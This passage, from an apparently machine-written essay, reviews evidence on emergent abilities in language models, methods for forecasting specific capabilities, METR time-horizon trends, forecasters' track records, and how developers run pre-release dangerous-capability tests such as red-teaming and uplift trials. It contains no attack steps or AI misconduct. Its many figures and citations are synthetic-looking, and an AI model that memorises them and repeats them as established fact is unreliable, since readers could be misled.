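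Small tests and gaps between model sizes make the jumps look sharper. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which makes it look as if it lacks the ability altogether. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in only four sizes, with nothing between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so even a gradual improvement across that range would look like a sudden jump.

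### The evidence for the mirage

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

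Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at where other researchers had reported jumps. Of 39 metrics used in BIG-Bench, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92 per cent appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a point when the model ranks the correct option first. That share would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues could also rescore the outputs of Google's LaMDA models. When they used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

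Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained simple networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump on its own, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. The arithmetic and LaMDA results are better evidence for that.

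Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticise the arithmetic result in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724 does well by the edit count because only one digit is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that the chart with the extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent looks gentle. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that their formula predicts a rise of that shape, but the rise is still steep and could still surprise anyone who had not been applying the formula.

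Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff used to arrive at the count of five metrics. The cutoff required the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. If four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the gap would be only 8.5 times the typical step. The objection does not affect the 92 per cent figure, which came from labels that Wei assigned by hand.

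### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Scores on some tasks jump even when the test gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, phonetic transcription and translation from French to English. The translation example is weaker than it looks, because a metric that gives partial credit is not always smooth. The metric used for translation, BLEU, compares runs of words with a reference translation, and Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that it responds sharply to small changes in the error rate.

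Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offer stronger evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly along the way. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes did equally well once they had the same loss. (The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer in this experiment, so it is not comparable with the losses of Chinchilla or GPT-4.)

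Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams by the probability the models gave to the right option, a continuous measure, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this was not real progress. If four options are equally often correct, a model that always puts 100 per cent on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second score is twice as good, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues think the same thing happened with LaMDA, and that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the rescored tasks. Their conclusion depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

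Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat at first and then climbed gradually, so a developer who tests a model often during training would see the climb begin but would learn nothing from the flat stretch before it. Part of the threshold on MMLU may also come from the test's format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that MMLU scores jump once a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions, which is a separate skill from knowing the subject.

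Zhao and colleagues' main finding is that many of the jumps depend on chance. At each size, they trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on adding numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing almost completely. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model per size, as almost everyone does, may therefore see a sudden jump or a straight line depending on the seeds. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

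They found a similar pattern in real language models. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layers of each copy to random values, and continued training the copies on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies' scores split into two clusters. All the copies of a model three times the size scored around or above the level of guessing.

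If this holds for larger models, an ability that seems to appear unpredictably has a probability of appearing that changes smoothly with scale. Someone who could train several hundred copies of a frontier model could estimate that probability as an actuary estimates the chance of a fire. But a frontier model is too expensive to train more than once or twice, so its developer gets only one or two samples from a distribution that nobody has measured.

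Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps during the training of individual models. They studied ten versions of each of five small models, the largest with 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Several attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one, changed at the same time. When Baherwani and colleagues put the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy could do the task too. The jump therefore came from a change inside the model, not from the choice of metric.

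Sudden jumps in ability are compatible with a smooth loss curve, because loss combines the effects of many small skills that a model acquires at different times. Larger models acquired the skills earlier on average, and more reliably. But the tasks tested were simple and the models were all far smaller than commercial ones, so it is unclear whether sophisticated abilities develop the same way.

The answer also depends on the task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched abruptly between behaviours during pretraining, even when measured by a difference in probabilities, but that their performance on ten common datasets was stable. Berti and colleagues describe a study of more than 5,000 entries on a public leaderboard that found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. However, if individual models acquire an ability suddenly but at different sizes,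 pooling thousands of them will produce a gradual curve, so this is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. It is not yet known which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

### From smooth curves to warnings

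Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but said explicitly that others might be real. The public heard a stronger message from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, which reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine noted that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík doubts that the dispute over metrics matters much, arguing that switching to a continuous metric does not change the fact that the model has gained the ability.

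For risk, the important question is whether anyone could have predicted the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metric after other researchers had reported the jump in arithmetic. A forecaster has to choose the metric beforehand, then convert the predicted score into a chance of success on the whole task. For long tasks, that conversion magnifies small errors. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will get 98 per cent of tokens right, but it gets 99 per cent right. For a ten-token answer, the developer would have predicted 82 per cent accuracy and got 90. For a 100-token answer, it would have predicted 13 per cent and got 37, nearly three times as much.

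These figures also assume that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of tokens right in answers of ten tokens, an average of one error per answer. No answer is perfect if each contains exactly one error, but 90 per cent are perfect if the errors all fall in the same tenth of the answers. The smooth metric is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from it alone whether the model can do the task. The same difficulty arose with the two safety valves.

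Many harms depend on success at a whole task. A program that breaks into a computer network has to run, and a plan with ten necessary steps fails if one of them is wrong. For these harms, the all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues regard as distorting is the one that tracks the danger. If steady progress on each step raises the share of attacks a model completes from 3 per cent to 90 per cent, the jump in completed attacks is real. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people care about. Some harms grow gradually. Slightly more fluent spam, for example, probably deceives slightly more people.

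If people can make repeated attempts, a model can become dangerous earlier than a test of single attempts suggests. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model gives a perfect ten-token answer about once in 1,000 tries, which most tests would record as zero. But someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts and easily check which worked has a 62 per cent chance of at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that small models do slightly better than chance is therefore only partly reassuring. It means that the ability did not appear suddenly, but also that the usual test missed it when it was already present.

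Defenders of calculability can reasonably reply that developers can choose the smooth measure in advance. A developer could list the tasks that lead to serious harm, break them into steps, and record how much probability each new model gives to the right step. In the table of ten-token answers, per-token accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent while the share of perfect answers stays at 3 per cent or less. A developer who tracked per-token accuracy would therefore know that a steep rise in perfect answers was coming. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting with continuous metrics, or else with very large tests that can detect rare successes. Several research groups have since tried to forecast particular abilities before training.

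This would work for tasks like GPT-3's arithmetic, where the underlying measure starts to change long before the score does. It would have given no warning of the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied, because the probability of the right token stayed very low until the jump. On the exams that Du and colleagues used, it would have shown results no better than guessing until the loss fell to 2.2. It is also harder to apply to open-ended tasks. There may be thousands of ways to write a working program, so the probability a model gives to one reference version is weak evidence of whether it can write any of them.

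Post-training adds another difficulty because it can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Wei and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, which human raters preferred to much larger models. A curve fitted to pretrained models would not have predicted this preference.

Above all, the developer has to know which abilities to track. Wei and colleagues point out that developers do not explicitly include these tasks in pretraining, and that people probably do not know every task a language model can already do when prompted.

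## How well particular abilities have been forecast in advance

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of a particular ability while it was training GPT-4. According to its technical report, the company predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by extrapolating from models that used at most a thousandth as much computing power. It recorded the prediction before training finished. A program succeeds on HumanEval only if it passes the tests for its problem, and this all-or-nothing scoring can hide a model's early progress.

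The engineers got around this by estimating how often each smaller model solved each problem over many attempts. If a model solves a problem in 3 of 1,000 attempts, its pass rate is 0.003. They then fitted the formula

−(average of ln p) = a × C^(−k)

where p is the pass rate on a problem, C is computing power, and a and k are positive constants. The average runs over a group of problems. Suppose the left side is 4.6 for a small model, equivalent to a pass rate of 1 per cent on every problem, and 2.3, or 10 per cent, for a model with ten times the computing power. Each tenfold increase then halves the left side, so the formula predicts pass rates of 32 and 56 per cent for the next two.

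OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to plot, and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, rather than the average success rate that people usually quote. If a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, its average success rate is 50 per cent, but the average logarithm corresponds to 30 per cent.

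This was a real forecast of an ability, using a smooth measure that the engineers chose beforehand. But they could apply it only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. Detecting a pass rate of one in a million takes roughly a million attempts and an automatic check to find the one that worked. The method therefore cannot forecast abilities that smaller models show no sign of, which are the ones people most need to be warned about.

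The same report includes a task on which extrapolation would have got even the direction of change wrong. In the task, called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome went the other way. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

### Predicting one ability from others

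OpenAI could fit its curve because it could afford to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 models that other organisations had already released. The models came from 21 families, each containing models of different sizes that one developer had trained in much the same way. Models in some families are more capable than models in others trained with the same computing power, so no single curve relating computing power to test scores would fit them all.

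Ruan and colleagues therefore began by summarising each model's scores on standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. A single number, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three numbers accounted for about 97 per cent. If S is such a summary, their method amounts to fitting two relationships:

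S = θ × ln C + ν

ln(q / (1 − q)) = β × S + α

The upper equation relates the summary to computing power, with constants θ and ν that differ between families. The lower one relates the summary to q, the success rate on some harder task, and its constants are the same for every family. It produces an S-shaped curve. If each unit of S adds one to the left side, a model's success rate could go from 5 per cent to 12, 27 and then 50 as S rises by three units. Someone who saw only the first two scores might think the ability was missing.

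Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to predict how stronger models would do on several tasks that other researchers had called emergent. They also predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering. They used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps. Programming skill mattered most for performance as an agent.

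GPT-4 had been public for more than a year by then, so this was a test on held-out data rather than a forecast of something unknown, though Ruan and colleagues did publish their fitted curves in advance for later models. More fundamentally, their prediction started from GPT-4's scores on simple benchmarks, which nobody can measure until a model exists. The method can tell a developer with a newly trained model roughly what to expect from expensive tests. To forecast abilities before training, the developer would also need the upper equation, whose constants depend on the model family, and changing the recipe starts a new family. The equation fitted well within existing families, with an R² above 0.9, but many families contain only three to five models, and a straight line often fits so few points well.

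### Why many test scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice exam performance is often harder to forecast than agent performance, even though the model only has to pick a letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks.

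*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* found that the relationship between computing power and results on individual multiple-choice questions weakens as a model's output is converted into a score. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option, which improves fairly regularly with computing power. The tester then converts this into an ordinary probability, divides it by the total probability of all the listed options, and checks whether the right option came first.

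Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong one 1 per cent, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 4 and 5 per cent. The probability of the right option has doubled, but the answer has changed from correct to incorrect. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues thought that scaling laws for the wrong options might be possible. This adds to the earlier argument about metrics, because even if the probability of the right option changes smoothly and is forecast perfectly, that is not enough to work out the score.

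Forecasts of particular abilities often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39 per cent of them. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. The paper also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

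The 39 per cent figure comes from models that were small by commercial standards, so it does not measure how often forecasts for frontier models succeed. A task that shows no trend among small models may show one in larger models. But a developer deciding whether to rely on a curve has only its smaller models to go by. OpenAI's success with HumanEval shows that some abilities are predictable, but Lourie and colleagues' result means that a developer cannot assume the next ability will be. Their result also shows that published successes can mislead, because a researcher who tries many tasks and reports only those with smooth trends will make forecasting look easier than it is.

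### Loss and ability after post-training

All these methods mainly relate ability to pretraining, although much of what models can do now comes from post-training. In December 2026, Kaplan compared loss and ability directly, using OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's models.

To measure ability he used a capability index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has an internal version with many private benchmarks. Such an index assumes that the chance of a model getting a question right is

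P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting this to many models and questions at once puts them on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report that lists Kaplan's figures, the models known as Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models differed even more:

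| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

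The figures also give some evidence that loss helps predict ability. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. That is about 0.36 points for each 0.001 reduction in loss, and loss may account for less than that, because GPT-4.5 was newer and may also have had better post-training. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between o3 and GPT-4o would explain less than one point of o3's 22-point lead. Loss therefore seems to help predict ability among models with similar post-training, but to be nearly useless for comparing models whose post-training is very different. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

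Outsiders can check Anthropic's index only imperfectly. The reference page *Epoch AI* notes that the index's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, because few results connect the internal benchmarks with the external data. But the two sets of scores agree reasonably well for o1 and o3. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, so the large gap between these OpenAI models does not depend on Anthropic's private tests.

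Ivanov used the 19 reasoning models whose loss he had measured, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to separate the contribution of pretraining from everything else. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss before post-training and its release date, with an R² of 0.90. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best score among open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

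Ivanov concluded that if companies agreed to cap pretraining loss, as OpenAI had suggested, progress would slow by half at most. Even a developer that predicted its next model's loss perfectly would therefore still have to predict the roughly half of progress that comes from something other than lower pretraining loss.

Ivanov doubted that his estimate would carry over to the leading closed models, and Kaplan's figures suggest he was right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher, which amounts to 15 points a year at almost the same loss. From GPT-4o to o3, which took eleven months, the rate was 24 points a year. These rates are higher partly because both comparisons span the arrival of reasoning models. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out whatever models gained from that change. If developers of open models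 tune them harder to public benchmarks, some of the 6.9 points may also come from that tuning. Under a cap, companies would also put more effort into post-training than they did when they built the models in his sample.

METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use long stretches of reasoning would also explain the table. GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 makes far better use of the text it writes for itself. If the hypothesis is right, developers would need to forecast how well a model uses its own reasoning as reliably as they now forecast loss.

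### Time horizons

Forecasters without a developer's data usually extrapolate a trend in ability over time. Ordinary benchmarks suit this poorly because models go from very low to nearly perfect scores within a few years, after which the benchmark can't measure further progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale that can cover many years. It measures a task by how long it takes skilled people, and a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes 50% of the time.

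David Rein, a member of the METR team behind the measure, gave examples of tasks in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Recognising which of several files probably contains a password takes a person a few seconds, and GPT-2 could do it in 2019. Writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal representation of words has been scrambled takes about eight hours. METR had people attempt many of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person would not dominate the result. It estimated the times for the other tasks.

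METR then finds how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A curve of the kind it uses is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks a ninety-ninth as long. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then be 80 per cent reliable on tasks of nearly seven hours, but 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

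Rein acknowledged that task length is a rough stand-in for difficulty. METR used people with relevant expertise because it wanted to measure something like the number of actions a task requires, rather than how much a person must know. Models could solve mathematics olympiad problems that very few people can solve while failing at fairly simple errands, and a scale based on rare knowledge would miss that. Most of the tasks involve software, partly because METR worries most about abilities in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and partly because software is easy to check automatically.

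Over roughly the first six years of data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could cause an error of this second kind.

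But the doubling time has shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 so far in 2025. By November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at about 110 days, or 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

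When METR published its estimate in March 2025 that time horizons double every seven months, the best horizon was about one hour. Twenty months of growth at that rate gives 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, by November 2026. The measured horizon was nearly four times that. A guess in March 2025 that horizons would double every 3.6 months would have predicted 47 hours, too high by a factor of 1.7. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between, but it shows how an exponential trend can fit years of data and still forecast poorly less than two years ahead.

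### When trends change

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released over the following months. It then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

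Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for these measures. Reasoning models had started with a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted the results almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The forecasts from these curves are nearly the same for the next few months, but they differ enormously within a few years.

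The two-line fit is also a weak guide to forecasting because nobody could have drawn the second line before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Even with hindsight, the change is hard to date. Epoch AI puts the acceleration of its index in April 2024, five months before those models came out, and the acceleration of METR's time horizon in October. At the start of 2024, a forecaster looking at the index would have seen a clean straight line and could not have told from it that progress was about to become almost twice as fast.

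Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models got five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data, so the test might have missed a change. But the result fits a wider pattern in which progress sped up mostly on measures of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

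METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that depend more on judgement. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, but did worse on the others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 3.6-month doubling time was not measured on those tasks and may not apply to them.

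### Extrapolated horizons and everyday work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared such trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam estimated models' time horizons from their scores on Epoch's index, a common shortcut, and compared them with the length of task that models completed with 80 per cent success inside the two companies. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

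For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the shortcut gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for the internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so the gap was widening.

Part of this gap comes from the shortcut rather than from METR's measurements. The extrapolated 26.7 hours are for 80 per cent success, whereas METR measured up to 27 hours for 50 per cent. If success falls with task length as in the example above, METR's measured figure would correspond to nearly seven hours at 80 per cent. That is about a quarter of the extrapolated figure but still about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so most of the disagreement remains.

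The rest of the gap probably reflects a difference in the tasks. METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A request inside a company may depend on old decisions, unfinished code and what a colleague meant, and some requests may be impossible. Naam credits METR with understanding this and trying to correct for it. His critics replied that Epoch's index is a poor basis for the comparison, that impossible tasks distort the internal figures, and that Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, may be far ahead. A lead by Anthropic could explain a gap between companies, but not the 33-fold gap for the same OpenAI models.

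Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now. How misleading they are about risk depends on which kind of task a harm resembles. Someone looking for a flaw in a widely used program can copy the program, try thousands of approaches, and see at once which ones work. These conditions are close to METR's, and a success rate well below 80 per cent would be enough. Running a long fraud against a particular organisation is more like the work inside OpenAI, because it depends on people and details that the attacker cannot fully see. A single time horizon cannot predict both. A forecaster who uses METR's figure for the fraud, or Naam's for the software flaw, could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

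### The forecasters' record

Several people and groups have made explicit forecasts of AI progress that others can now check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

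Todd included his own forecasts from March 2025, which extended existing trends to the end of 2026 and were too low. He had expected more progress than most people, and critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted extremely fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the people behind the scenario, found that measurable progress in its first year had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75 per cent, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. ryan_greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but in September Rein put them at about two hours.

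| Forecast | Predicted | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, extended from March 2025 | About 7 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| Todd, FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
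| *AI 2027*, measurable progress | The scenario's own pace | About 65 per cent of it, later 75 |
| A possible jump that ryan_greenblatt considered | 8 hours by August 2025 | About 2 hours in September 2025 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. Revenue depends on how much people use AI and what they pay for it, so it measures a later link in the chain more than it measures ability. The jump to eight hours was a possibility rather than a central prediction. Benchmark percentages exaggerate some errors, because scores rise fastest in the middle of the range, where a modest underestimate of ability leads to a large underestimate of the score. But the gap between 32 and 94 per cent is too large for this to explain fully.

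The superforecasters' excellent record in geopolitics did not carry over to AI, which shows why Knight wanted a forecaster's record to come from one field. Eighteen months is also a short record. The forecasts in the table share a cause of error, because most of them depended on how quickly reinforcement learning would improve models at tasks with checkable answers. Anyone who misjudged that would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. Like the two safety valves, the forecasts are not independent, and treating them as if they were overstates how much anyone has learned about forecasting AI.

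Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders expect in six months will take between six and 18 months. This rule of thumb would have worked well over the 18 months he studied, but he derived it from that same period, so its first real test will be the forecasts those leaders are making now.

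## What capability testing before release can and cannot establish

A developer that cannot forecast a model's abilities can still measure them once the model exists. The leading companies do this before release, under safety policies that share a basic procedure. The company chooses a harm it fears, decides how capable a model would have to be to contribute to that harm, and tests whether the new model is that capable. If it is, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the work into assessing capabilities and assessing mitigations.

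### The steps of an assessment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, tests can measure it, people could not already cause the harm with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of ability met these conditions in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

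The conditions keep the list short, but they also exclude dangers for reasons other than low probability. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It dropped political persuasion from the framework because the harm did not fit the definition, and now handles it through other policies. Slow harms that people might still remedy do not qualify either. This approach may be reasonable for a company deciding on one release, but calculating a risk requires a list of possible outcomes, and this list covers only severe, measurable dangers.

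In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 would. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help once someone connects it to the equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had worked out what the Critical safeguards should be.

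The cheapest tests are automated question sets. OpenAI's biology questions cover five stages of an attack, from the idea to the release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. For each set, the company decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network. These tasks have become more important as models have become able to work for hours with a web browser and a code editor. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations simply prompted models as a chatbot user would. Such tests reveal little about how a model handles long tasks with tools.

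Testers usually want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best tools available. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. They can notice things a fixed question set would miss, such as an error that a trained biologist would immediately correct. But their conclusions depend on who they are and how long they have with the model.

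A human uplift trial comes closest to measuring what the High threshold describes, the difference a model makes to a person. Researchers randomly divide novices into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary resources, and compare how many complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The difficulty is recruiting enough people to measure the difference precisely. Suppose each group has 40 people, and 9 succeed with the model against 5 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to +26. This result is consistent with the model giving no help and with it tripling a novice's chance of success. Narrowing the interval to a quarter of its width would take 16 times as many people.

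After testing, staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. It considers the preset scores but also uses what OpenAI calls holistic judgement. If the model is over the threshold, the committee then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

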